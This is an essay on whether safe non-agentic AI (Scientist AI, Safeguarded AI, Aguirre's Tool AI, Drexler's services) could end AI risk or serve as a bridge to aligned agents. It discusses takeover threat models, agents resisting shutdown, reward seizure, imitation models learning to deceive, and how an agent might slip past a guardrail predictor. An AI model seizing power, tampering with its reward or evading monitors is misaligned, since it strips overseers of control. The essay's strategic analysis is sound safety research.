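# Safe non-agentic AI as a final end state or as a bridge to aligned agents

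## What it would mean for a safe AI system to end the risk

Companies at the frontier of artificial intelligence are mostly building agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions over time to reach goals. A smaller group of researchers proposes alternatives. Some want non-agentic AI, meaning systems that answer, predict or explain but don't have or pursue goals about the state of the world. Others accept systems that act, but only within limits that people have checked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero work on Scientist AI. The company Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the UK government, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI.

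All three agendas respond to the fear that people will lose control of a very capable agent. It is less clear what their proponents expect to happen once the safe system works. They may expect it to be all that humanity needs, in which case something must also prevent everyone else from building dangerous agents indefinitely. Or they may expect researchers to use the safe system to learn how to build superintelligent agents that can be trusted. Then the system has to be good at safety research, and the research has to finish before somebody builds a dangerous agent.

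### Why goals matter

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Much of the worry about it concerns its goals. An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run, gathering resources and stopping people from changing that goal. A person who can switch the agent off or retrain it is therefore an obstacle, even if nobody gave the agent a hostile aim. This incentive does little harm in a weak agent because people notice and step in, but a superintelligent agent might anticipate and evade their intervention.

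The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024), describes the systems that people in the field fear most: agents that understand their own strategic position, plan over long periods and have vastly superhuman abilities of nearly every kind. He treats a takeover attempt as a choice in which the agent compares what it could get by seizing power with the best it could get otherwise. An agent may behave well because it wants nothing that a takeover would bring, or only because a takeover seems unlikely to succeed. In the second case, it has no reason to keep behaving well when its chances improve.

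*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the argument that AI threatens humanity to two premises, roughly one about how powerful AI systems will become and one about what such systems would do to us. Proponents of non-agentic AI can accept that AI will become very powerful but deny that it must turn against people, because a system without goals has nothing to gain from a takeover. But this reasoning covers only systems without goals, so the risk from agents that other people build remains.

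### The risk period

The risk period is the time during which someone could build or release an AI that causes a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. If one laboratory makes its agent safe, the period continues, because another can still release an unsafe one. The risk includes misuse as well as runaway agents, since even a system with no goals may give a pandemic virus design to a person who asks for it.

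Writers on the subject often call it the "acute risk period". An early use comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which set out its view of the world's situation in a fundraising appeal that December. MIRI started from the outcome it hoped for and asked, step by step, what would most likely have to come before it:

- A good long-run future requires a stable period, in which people can work out what such a future looks like and perhaps solve "the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability.)
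- A stable period requires an end to the acute risk period, because MIRI expected catastrophic results if people made irreversible decisions under strong time pressure.
- Ending the acute risk period requires some risk-mitigating technology. MIRI thought that AGI would most likely supply it, by automating a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
- That requires a "minimal aligned AGI", which in turn requires a well-run project with a long enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety, and with a detailed understanding of how its own system solves problems.

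*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects two misreadings of the list. Some readers thought it was MIRI's own plan, but MIRI was not trying to develop AGI and had only described the most likely route to a good outcome. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned", but MIRI wanted minimal capability and as much work on alignment as possible.

MIRI treated the end of the acute risk period as an intermediate step. A limited AI system would end the danger, and people would then take their time over the full problem. That system would carry out tasks, unlike a predictor (a non-agentic system that outputs the probability that a statement is true). Proponents of non-agentic AI who speak of ending the acute risk period are therefore borrowing a goal from people who expected a carefully restricted agent to reach it.

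David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad" and later led Safeguarded AI at ARIA, took up the phrase in December 2022. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* he asked, as he had in an earlier post, how people could best design an AI that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating dangers worse than the ones they already face. In a footnote, he called the system a "stop-gap" that would hold off catastrophe while people worked out more of the philosophy that a lasting solution needs. The coalition behind it might limit its top-level policy to some number of decades, weighing the harm of locking the world into one arrangement against the time needed for "a more ambitious form of AI alignment".

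Dalrymple's stop-gap would also do more than answer questions. He expected it to spend an initial period after deployment building infrastructure on a planetary scale. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated and referred readers to his programme thesis for Safeguarded AI.

The entry *Acute Risk Period* on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong uses the phrase more broadly, for the whole stretch of history in which it is possible to destroy civilisation, by nuclear war as well as by AI. On that definition the period ends only when humanity is technologically mature and has spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. No predictor or gatekeeper could bring that about in the near future. Whether the three agendas could end the period is an open question only in the narrower sense, which concerns catastrophes from AI.

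### Solving the problem and avoiding it

Carlsmith's essay begins its account of success with two aims. The first is for people to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning a takeover flagrantly against the intentions and interests of the humans who design and use the AI. The second is for them to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as an end to disease or very good advice. People who could use AI to end disease but decide not to would still have access.

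He then distinguishes three outcomes. People have *avoided* the alignment problem if no takeover occurs and nobody has built superintelligent agents. They have *handled* it if somebody has built such agents and no takeover occurs. They have *solved* it if they have handled it, have access to the main benefits, and can get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves. On his definition, people can solve the problem even if the agents don't share human values, as long as people control the agents and get useful work out of them.

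In the essay, Carlsmith lists non-agentic systems as one way of avoiding the problem, alongside systems with narrow abilities, systems that look only a short way ahead, and agents only somewhat better than humans. He thinks it may be possible to avoid the problem without losing much of the benefit, and that even a major loss could be worth accepting if it sufficiently reduced the chance of a takeover.

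His reservation is that avoiding the alignment problem may not last. The world is avoiding it now, in his sense, because nobody has yet built a superintelligent agent. Unless avoidance prevents such agents from ever being built or turns into handling the problem, it will eventually fail. A proposal for safe non-agentic AI therefore has to include either a permanent barrier to building these agents or an account of how people will eventually live with them.

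### End states, bridges and a world that can withstand agents

An end state is a situation in which the risk period is over and the plan needs no further dangerous step. A bridge is a system that people intend to use for a limited time, chiefly to help them make a later, more powerful system safe. A system's design alone does not determine whether it leads to an end state or serves as a bridge. Even a flawless predictor would not end the risk by itself. It could contribute to an end state if governments used it to police a permanent ban on dangerous agents, and it would be a bridge if researchers used it to help design the next generation of AI.

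Bridges also differ in how much danger remains while people are using them. MIRI's minimal AGI would end the risk period first, and the builders of fully autonomous AGI would come later, without competing against rivals. With a predictor that speeds up safety research during a race, the danger continues until the research succeeds and the people who build the most powerful systems adopt the results. Carlsmith calls intermediate goals of this sort "waystations" in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. His examples include automated alignment researchers and a global pause, which is not an AI system.

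Besides serving as an end state or a bridge to aligned agents, a safe AI system might make the world robust enough for people to release agents even if the agents themselves were not trustworthy. It could, for example, help engineers remove the software flaws that attackers exploit, or protect power grids and laboratories. People would still have no guarantee of what an agent wanted, but they would have reason to think it could not do irrecoverable damage.

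The case for this also draws on Carlsmith, who uses the term "vulnerability-to-alignment condition" for a state of the world in which AI systems could take over if they chose to. Human survival would then depend on what those systems want. He argues that a superintelligent agent might easily overpower today's world, but that this does not mean it could overpower the world that exists when someone builds one. People can improve the world's defences in the meantime. Better defences would make takeover attempts fail more often, and an agent that expected to fail would have less reason to try. In his terms, this would be a way of handling the alignment problem, because the agents would exist.

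Whether safe non-agentic AI can end the risk depends heavily on whether only a superintelligent agent can keep another one from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith calls this claim "Need SI-agent to stop SI-agent." He finds it plausible but not clearly true, and he wants people to look for ways to make it false. If it is true, secure software and hardened infrastructure will not be enough. People would have to rely on superintelligent agents for defense, and safety would again depend on those agents' motives. Even if the agents never joined forces, they could push humans aside while fighting one another.

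Resilience has meanwhile become its own field of policy. The current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* gives societal resilience (the ability of infrastructure and institutions to withstand attacks and failures) priority over the international agreement that the programme once hoped for. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, covers societal resilience separately from building trustworthy systems and control. RAND, the American policy research organisation, argues that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily between systems. Much of this work concerns recovery from disruption, though, and a country that recovers quickly from AI-caused outages may still be unable to stop a superintelligent agent that is trying to seize power.

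### How far "non-agentic" fits

Of the three agendas, the label suits Scientist AI best. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a pure predictor and described ways to keep agency from emerging in it, such as a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world. Even so, their proposal included a bridge from the beginning, since one of the three main uses they foresaw was to help people build superintelligent AI more safely.

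Cognitive emulation restricts how a system reasons so that people can follow and bound what it does, but a system restricted this way could still carry out tasks. Safeguarded AI fits the label "non-agentic" even less well. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) centers on a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid, where the agents act in the world continuously.

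The agendas share an idea close to a remark Carlsmith makes about alignment in general. He thinks that an "honest question-answerer", together with the ability to make other systems' behaviour depend on its answers, would probably be enough, and that nobody needs to give a superintelligence a perfect copy of human values. In such an arrangement, the non-agentic system is a check on other systems, which may well include an agent.

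### Four questions

Since the labels do not settle what a plan is for, it helps to put the same questions to each one.

1. *What is the last system the plan names?* Proponents often describe their safe system at length and mention its successor in a clause. If the successor is a superintelligent agent, the safe system is a bridge, however little space the agent gets. In MIRI's chain the last system is fully autonomous AGI, which belongs to the stable period after the risk period has ended.

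2. *What does the plan do about agents built by other people?* Carlsmith's standard is that no other actor should cause a takeover by building less safe systems. He adds that this depends on the competition actually present. A slow and expensive method can be good enough if a treaty has slowed everyone else, and a cheap one can fail in an open race. A plan can try to outrun its rivals, bind them by agreement or defend against what they release. If it does none of these, it protects only the people who adopt it.

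3. *Are superintelligent agents planned, postponed or ruled out?* To rule them out, people need a barrier that holds for good, even as computers get cheaper and knowledge spreads. To postpone them, people need some idea of how long the delay should last and what has to be true before it ends. Dalrymple's "some number of decades" is an answer of this kind, if a loose one. A plan that says nothing about superintelligent agents has left the decision to whoever builds one first.

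4. *What event marks the end of the risk period?* Some writers have looked for a "pivotal act", a single large act that is enough to change humanity's course. The alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is to spread the change over many acts by many people and institutions, which costs more in coordination but may involve less extreme risk-taking. A gradual process may be the more practicable of the two, but it is harder to say when it has finished. A ban comes into force on a known date, whereas nobody can point to the day on which the world's software and institutions became strong enough, and the agents they must withstand will keep improving.

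## Stopping at tools for good

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to stop companies from building AGI and superintelligence, and wants the industry to build controllable tools instead. This comes closer to a pure end state than any of the three agendas, because it would never require a further dangerous step. The stop has no end date, but Aguirre doesn't insist that it last forever. He proposes to hold back "at least for a while", and thinks humanity might later choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it understands them well enough and has discussed the matter worldwide.

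### What Aguirre would not build

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). Full AGI combines all three at or above the level of top human experts. An auction bidding bot has autonomy but little else. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but can play only Go. A self-driving car has autonomy in a narrow field, and Aguirre would regulate but not forbid it. His "Tool AI" is therefore broader than non-agentic AI. It includes narrow agents and general assistants of limited ability, as long as people can control them.

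One of his reasons for stopping there is that nobody knows how to make an AI care about what people want, rather than just act as if it does. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the company would act so much faster than the fern, and in so many more ways, that the fern couldn't be said to control it.

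He uses the same analogy against the AI companies' plan to have each generation of AI align the next. Suppose the fern charms a first grader into looking after it. The first grader writes instructions for a second grader, who writes some for a third, and so on up to the chief executive. Each handover may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only as far as its leaders happen to care about ferns. This objection is strongest against a chain of agents. A tool that helped people understand what they were building would keep them in the chain, so the analogy doesn't rule out every bridge.

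His other reasons would remain even if somebody solved alignment. AGI could replace workers one for one, and competition would push executives and generals to hand over decisions until they did little more than click "yes". If one country came close to an obedient AGI, its nuclear-armed rivals would see a threat to their existence and have a strong motive to steal or destroy it. The Keep the Future Human website has since announced a second essay in which he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it. Someone who accepts these reasons would not consider an aligned agent controlled by one government a safe end state, and would see little appeal in using non-agentic AI as a bridge to it.

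### What tools are supposed to deliver

Aguirre thinks people can get almost everything they want from AI without AGI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Developers could also split a fixed training budget evenly between building a general model and making it very good in a few fields. They could join several components, some of them opaque, into a larger system whose workings people can monitor. In medicine and physics, such tools would go to human researchers, and he sees no need for a data centre full of artificial ones.

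He accepts that cures for every disease, and an end to ageing, would arrive later. He thinks the delay is worth it because rushing would be a much worse mistake than waiting too long. People who wait can still build AGI when they know how to do it safely, and nearly everyone will still benefit, but people who rush may not get another chance. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is, since people who die in the meantime of diseases that AGI could have cured get nothing from the wait.

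People would make the important decisions themselves. If a tool acts alone, its developer would have to state the probability that it exceeds its limits and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. The strongest justification would be formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, such as that a person can always switch it off. In early 2025 engineers could do this only for fairly short programs and simple properties, though he expected AI to expand what they could verify.

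Aguirre acknowledges that tools could help someone design a chemical weapon, impersonate people on a large scale, manipulate them, or displace many workers within years. His answer to whether society can manage these risks is "a clear...maybe", and he limits even that to tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Companies have since released much stronger systems, so his answer covers only some of the tools they could offer now.

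### What would keep the stop in place

He argues that no company or country can stop alone while the others keep racing. Governments would have to restrain companies and then make agreements with one another. At a minimum, the United States and China would each have to decide for its own reasons that it didn't want superintelligence, and then accept verification. He hopes they will come to see the contest as a suicide race, much as Washington and Moscow came to see nuclear war once they understood that nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker who faced no retaliation. He also points out that armies have chosen not to raise cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. He concedes that efforts to prevent major powers from developing something they strongly want have a poor record.

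The backstop is two caps on computing power. No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, including training, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. Governments could enforce the caps through the few firms that design and make the specialised chips. Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade, as chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient.

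The caps are meant mainly to prevent superintelligence. To guard against AGI, which might fit under the caps, he relies first on liability. Companies that build systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. A developer could avoid the harsher rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Licensing would follow, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to provide numerical safety guarantees before they begin.

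Liability deters companies better than states, because a government laboratory that builds an agent for its own military has little to fear from a lawsuit. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a rival proposal that would route all frontier development through one international body, but he thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

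People were arguing about whether AI could remain a tool long before there were language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he wouldn't recommend donations to the institute, now called MIRI. The institute hoped to work out goals that would be safe to give to an immensely powerful agent. He put the chance that launching such an agent would end in catastrophe above 90 percent, even if a hundred of the ablest experts had checked the design, because the outcome would depend entirely on an untested theory.

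His alternative was an AI that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, after which the user can take it or leave it. He described a tool and an agent as programs with the same first step, in which each calculates the action that would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

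- Intelligent software scores possible actions before it takes any of them.
- Programmers can separate the scoring from the execution and replace execution with a report.
- A program that only scores and reports doesn't want anything, so it has no reason to trick its user.
- People can therefore have a general AI that is extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had already written that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this too vague to count against his proposal. Yudkowsky replied at length later that year, mainly disputing that scoring and reporting are inherently harmless.

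He pointed out that no computer can score every possible action. Mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years and a cluster of computers to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in twenty moves or fewer. An AI that did better would have to do original research and write its own software. Its plans would then depend on how it searched and on what its user had asked for, and the user would see only the plan.

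Reporting is no simpler. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, the full reason was a tree of billions of positions. A program that gives people a shorter explanation needs a standard for choosing it, and the obvious standards go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon, and in despair he kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

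Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but thought making it safe would take the same expertise as making an agent safe.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that programmers had often built clear interfaces for complicated software. Later events gave both sides some support. Until about 2024 the leading language models mostly answered questions, which fits the view that a very general system can be largely passive. Aguirre attributes this partly to design but mostly to the models' incompetence at complex actions. On the other hand, such a model computes its answers with billions of learned numbers that even its developers can't read. Google Maps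 reassures its users because they can see the options and change the settings, but a language model gives them no comparable view of how it reached its answer.

Karnofsky's 2012 proposal also treated tools as a possible bridge to agents. He expected a tool to help researchers examine and test any set of goals they might one day give an agent. He considered the possibility that somebody would launch an agent to seize power. He thought such a person would be too reckless to use a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. He didn't say what that security would be.

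### The pressure to become an agent

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, argued in a 2016 essay that a world of tools would be unstable. His argument has an economic part and a technical part:

- Customers want results, and a system that acts immediately can deliver more than one that waits for a person to approve each step.
- Thinking also consists of choices, such as what data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which outside source to consult. A system that learns to make these choices well will become more intelligent than one that doesn't.
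- Developers and customers who compete with each other will adopt whatever works better.
- Tools will therefore lose out to agents, even if everyone starts with tools.

If the economic part alone were true, a tool could be as intelligent as an agent and merely slower to use. The technical part is a more serious problem for tools, because it means that developers who forbid a system to choose its own steps also limit its intelligence.

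Karnofsky's case depends on a clear separation between working out an action and taking one. Gwern denies that this separation exists, because he thinks working things out already involves taking actions. Aguirre could accept much of Gwern's argument. He admits that when developers try hard to increase autonomy, generality or intelligence, the other two tend to rise as well, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. But he disputes the assumption that competition will continue without rules. If companies face ruinous liability for agents but not for tools, they may earn more from tools.

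Gwern's technical point also proves less about danger than about ability. A program that decides which article to read next is making a choice, but it need not have a goal about the state of the world. It might acquire one in training, particularly if developers reward it for what it achieves outside the computer, but the argument about efficiency doesn't show that it would.

### Drexler's bounded services

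In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. He imagined a large and growing collection of AI systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. One of the jobs would be developing new AI services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system having broad goals or rewriting itself.

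His premises are that a wide enough range of services could do every useful task people would want from an AGI, and that a system built to complete one bounded job doesn't need long-range plans of its own. If both are true, people could have superintelligent abilities without a superintelligent agent in overall charge.

Drexler doesn't object to AI that acts or learns which actions work. He can accept Gwern's claim that learning to choose actions makes a system more capable, but deny that these gains require a single unified agent. His case is weakest on coordination. In a long project, someone has to decide which service to use next and what to do when one fails. That job is valuable, and an AI that did it over months across many fields would look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. People who kept the job for themselves would be slower than competitors who gave it to an AI.

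Aguirre cites Drexler's model as a detailed version of the composite systems he favours. He grants that these systems may need more engineering than one huge network, but relies on his proposed caps to make the huge network impractical. Drexler proposed no such restriction. He argued that a well-prepared world, with strong AI services devoted to its security, could withstand even a superintelligent agent with bad goals.

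### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Developers turned predictors into agents in stages. They trained networks to predict text and then used human feedback to turn them into assistants. Next, they trained models to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 percent and its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78 and 88 percent, compared with an average of about 70 percent for human experts. Developers also gave the models tools, such as a web browser and the ability to run programs, and wrapped them in software that passes the result of each step back to the model and prompts it for the next. Finally, they trained the models further to use these tools and this software.

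Aguirre reports that the industry informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". At the time he thought it 90 percent likely that existing models combined with known techniques would reach human-level agency. By 2026 companies were selling agents that could work on a programming task for hours, and training models on long tasks had become normal practice.

A modest improvement in how reliably a system performs each step can turn a useless agent into a good one, which helps explain why agents took off when they did. If a system gets each step of a twenty-step task right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about 12 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step it succeeds a little over half the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 98 percent of the time. Training on long tasks improves this per-step reliability. Companies had built assistants for several years largely because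 their agents didn't work, and when the agents began to work, they sold those too.

Gwern was right about the direction. The GPQA scores also give limited support to the technical half of his argument, since models that had learned to choose their own reasoning steps got better at a test that requires only answers. But a tool can also use that improvement. The scores are evidence that choosing reasoning steps makes a model more capable, but they provide little evidence about whether it must also act in the world.

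The commercial shift to agents doesn't show that tools can't compete, because no major government had imposed anything like the liability that Aguirre proposes. Investors were hoping to automate work, and a company will pay far more to replace an employee than to give that employee a better program. Aguirre would have predicted the same result under those conditions. His claim is about what companies would do if agents were legally dangerous to own, and nobody has tried that yet. A better test would compare the same model working freely and working with a person who approves each important action, and measure how much the approval slows the work and affects its quality.

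The shift does show that little separates a strong predictor from an agent. Developers needed extra software and training, but no new kind of machine. If a ban on agents left powerful general predictors available to everyone, people would still have most of what they need to build an agent. Aguirre wants strict limits on releasing such models openly, because people who have a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can remove its safeguards. He also suggests that developers train models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the tools less useful, and their usefulness is supposed to make them an acceptable substitute for agents.

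### Less useful tools and other people's agents

Critics of tools often combine two objections that need different answers. One is that tools are less useful than agents. This can be true without defeating the proposal, because the loss falls on the people who agree to stop at tools, and they may reasonably accept it for safety. The strength of the objection depends on how much usefulness they lose, and a proponent can try to reduce that loss, as Bengio's group did in 2026 when it set out to build an agent from its predictor.

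The other objection is that a safe tool does nothing about somebody else's unsafe agent. This would still be a problem if tools were every bit as good as agents. In its general form the argument is:

- One sufficiently powerful unsafe agent could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe, whoever built it.
- A safe system doesn't prevent anyone from building an unsafe one merely by existing.
- Unless something prevents it, some company, government or individual will eventually build one.
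- A safe system can therefore end the risk period only together with something that prevents such an agent or withstands it.

The argument applies as much to one laboratory's aligned agent as to a predictor. Drexler replies that a single unsafe agent would not be catastrophic in a well-defended world. Aguirre would use law and treaties to stop anyone from building one. In its 2024 programme, ARIA hoped to combine its gatekeepers with a cooperative way out of the danger.

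Aguirre can't easily fall back on Drexler's reply. He writes that good AI could perhaps contain powerful agents released to copy themselves and make money, but only if people delegated so much authority to it that they lost control anyway. Tools can still help in more limited ways, and he would like governments to fund AI that rewrites existing software in a provably secure form. But if he is right about containment, prevention has to succeed almost every time, including in countries that never signed the agreement.

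How hard that is depends partly on how much more useful agents are than tools. If tools deliver nearly everything people want, signatories to a treaty give up little, and cheating appeals mainly to those who want power over the rest. If agents are much better, every signatory has a lasting reason to cheat, which grows as chips get cheaper and agents improve. Even if Gwern is right about the economics, stopping is still possible, but governments would have to enforce the stop against their own commercial and military interests for as long as it lasted.

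## Scientist AI in 2025: a predictor for science, for checking agents and for safety research

Aguirre would use the law to limit the industry to building tools. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his twelve co-authors try to design a tool that would not be dangerous even if people made it extremely intelligent. They call it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who wants to understand the world but not to change it. It would answer people's questions with probabilities, and people would decide how to use them.

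The 2025 Scientist AI paper proposes three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to speed up their research, companies could use it to check what their agents are about to do, and safety researchers could use it to find out how to build a superintelligence safely. These uses imply different ways the risk period could end.

### Why they want a new way of training

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that either of the two main ways of training AI models can produce a dangerous agent. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards the system for good results. The paper compares this to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks to get fish, but a grown grizzly can take the fish out of the trainer's hand. Similarly, an AI that understood its own training might notice that its reward is a number in a computer's memory. If it gained control of that memory, it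 could give itself the highest reward at every moment from then on, as long as nobody switched it off. The paper argues that under mild assumptions this is the best strategy for a system that maximises reward, so a more capable system is more likely to find it.

The other method is imitation. A language model learns to continue text that people have written, and it has no reward to seize. But people have goals and sometimes lie to reach them, and a model that imitates them can learn to do the same. Imitation also doesn't limit a model to human-level ability, because the model learns from almost everybody's writing and its developers can run many copies that exchange information far faster than people can talk.

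Scientist AI is meant to be a predictor that explains why people write what they write. A model that imitates its training data learns to repeat a false claim in similar contexts. Scientist AI would instead treat the claim as an event with possible causes, such as the claim being true or its author wanting to mislead somebody.

### What makes a system an agent

The Scientist AI paper defines agency by three properties, which it calls pillars, and each comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take, which determine how much it can change the world. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome in the environment to another when everything else is equal.

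A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and learns only to match the evidence, has no such preference, but it gains one if its programmer makes it count mistakes about cats twice as heavily. By this standard, a language model that has learned only to predict text isn't goal-directed, but the later training that turns it into an assistant usually makes it so. Even without that later training, the model can behave like an agent if the prompt gives a goal and asks what a person with that goal would do next.

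The paper argues that a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to escape human control in the ways it describes, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the danger. A self-driving car, for example, has goals and can act on them, but it knows little except how to drive. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and its only action is to report a probability, which it can't choose freely because each question has one correct value. The design restricts both goals and the ability to act because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might prove incomplete.

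To pursue a goal across several actions, an agent also needs to remember the goal and its progress towards it. Scientist AI would keep no memory from one question or user to the next, so the same question would always get the same answer.

### How it would answer a question

The system has two parts. The first is a world model, an explicit representation of how some part of the world behaves. Here it is a neural network that writes down theories, in words or in formal notation, about what causes what. It gives each theory a probability according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

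probability of a theory given the data ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The first factor favours short theories, and each additional bit halves a theory's starting probability. The second favours theories that fit what people have observed. If two theories fit equally well, the shorter one gets more weight, but the longer one keeps some.

The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. In principle, it calculates that probability under each theory and averages the results, giving more weight to more probable theories. In practice, there are too many theories and unknown facts to go through. It is easy to calculate how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but calculating how likely it is to be raining if the grass is wet requires considering snow,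 sprinklers and every other way grass gets wet. A second neural network would therefore learn to estimate the average directly, by training on examples that the world model generates.

The paper illustrates this with the game of Go. Its rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became better than any human by practising on games generated from those rules, which gave it far more experience than human games could have. The hope is that science is similar, and that a fairly short description of how the world works could generate unlimited practice in answering questions about it.

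If this is right, more computing power makes the system safer. Training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and a larger network with more training gets closer to it. The paper contrasts this with current models, which it argues tend to become more deceptive as developers scale them up. But the guarantee holds only with unlimited computation. A real system could get the details of a theory wrong, or fail to think of the right theory at all. The paper compares the search for theories to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. It suggests giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least couldn't overlook those.

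When the Scientist AI paper was written, researchers had tried these methods only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for a small network to write out. The paper therefore proposed two parallel lines of work, a short-term one that would adapt an existing language model to explain and estimate risks, and a longer-term one that would train Scientist AI from scratch. The short-term version would be available sooner, but it starts from a model that learned by imitating people, which the proposal was meant to avoid, and the paper claims weaker assurances for it.

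### Speeding up science

Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI could suggest experiments without being an agent, by estimating how much knowledge each one is expected to add. Suppose that three theories explain why a drug works in some patients and fails in others. An experiment whose result depends heavily on which theory is true would help researchers decide between them, while one that would come out the same way under all three would not. People would carry out or simulate the proposed experiments and feed the results back in. A second copy of the system would screen the proposals for dangerous or unethical experiments.

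According to the paper, "the cycle repeats" once there are new results. The paper names no more powerful successor and concludes that "agentic AI may not be needed for scientific research". Of the three uses, this one comes closest to an end state. People would get new medicines and materials from a system that never has to become anything else. In Carlsmith's terms, they would avoid the alignment problem while keeping a good part of the benefits.

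Scientist AI would not end the risk period by itself, because other people could still release dangerous agents, but the authors think it could help indirectly. They think that only global coordination can stop companies and countries from racing, and that governments may find it easier to agree on rules if they can get many of the benefits of AI without agents. As with Aguirre's tools, this would do little to persuade a government that wants military superiority.

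### Checking what agents do

The second use assumes that society builds powerful agents anyway, and Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail for them. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the action doesn't go ahead if the estimate is above a set limit. People would have to trust the predictor instead of the agent.

Averaging over theories matters most here. Suppose an agent that manages a city's water system proposes to install a software update, and the predictor has three theories about the update. The scenario and its numbers are illustrative.

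| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update does what its description promises | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The update contains a fault | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Somebody has tampered with the update | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The contributions add up to about 0.006, and more than four fifths of that comes from a theory that is probably false. If the operators have set the limit at 0.001, the guardrail blocks the update. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.0001 and allowed the update.

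If the predictor had no theory that involved tampering, the two remaining theories would share all the probability. With the same numbers, the estimated risk would then be 0.001, which is exactly at the limit and not above it, so the update would go ahead. A guardrail of this kind therefore depends on the predictor having the relevant theory, and a capable agent trying to get past it would look for an action whose danger none of the predictor's theories covered.

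The idea comes from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, the one who is right may be outvoted. Always following the most alarmed member would ensure that the danger is never underestimated, but it would also let a single mistaken member veto anything. The weighted average in the table corresponds to the vote. The paper's main mathematical results concern a compromise, which is to follow the most alarmed member whose theory is still plausible.

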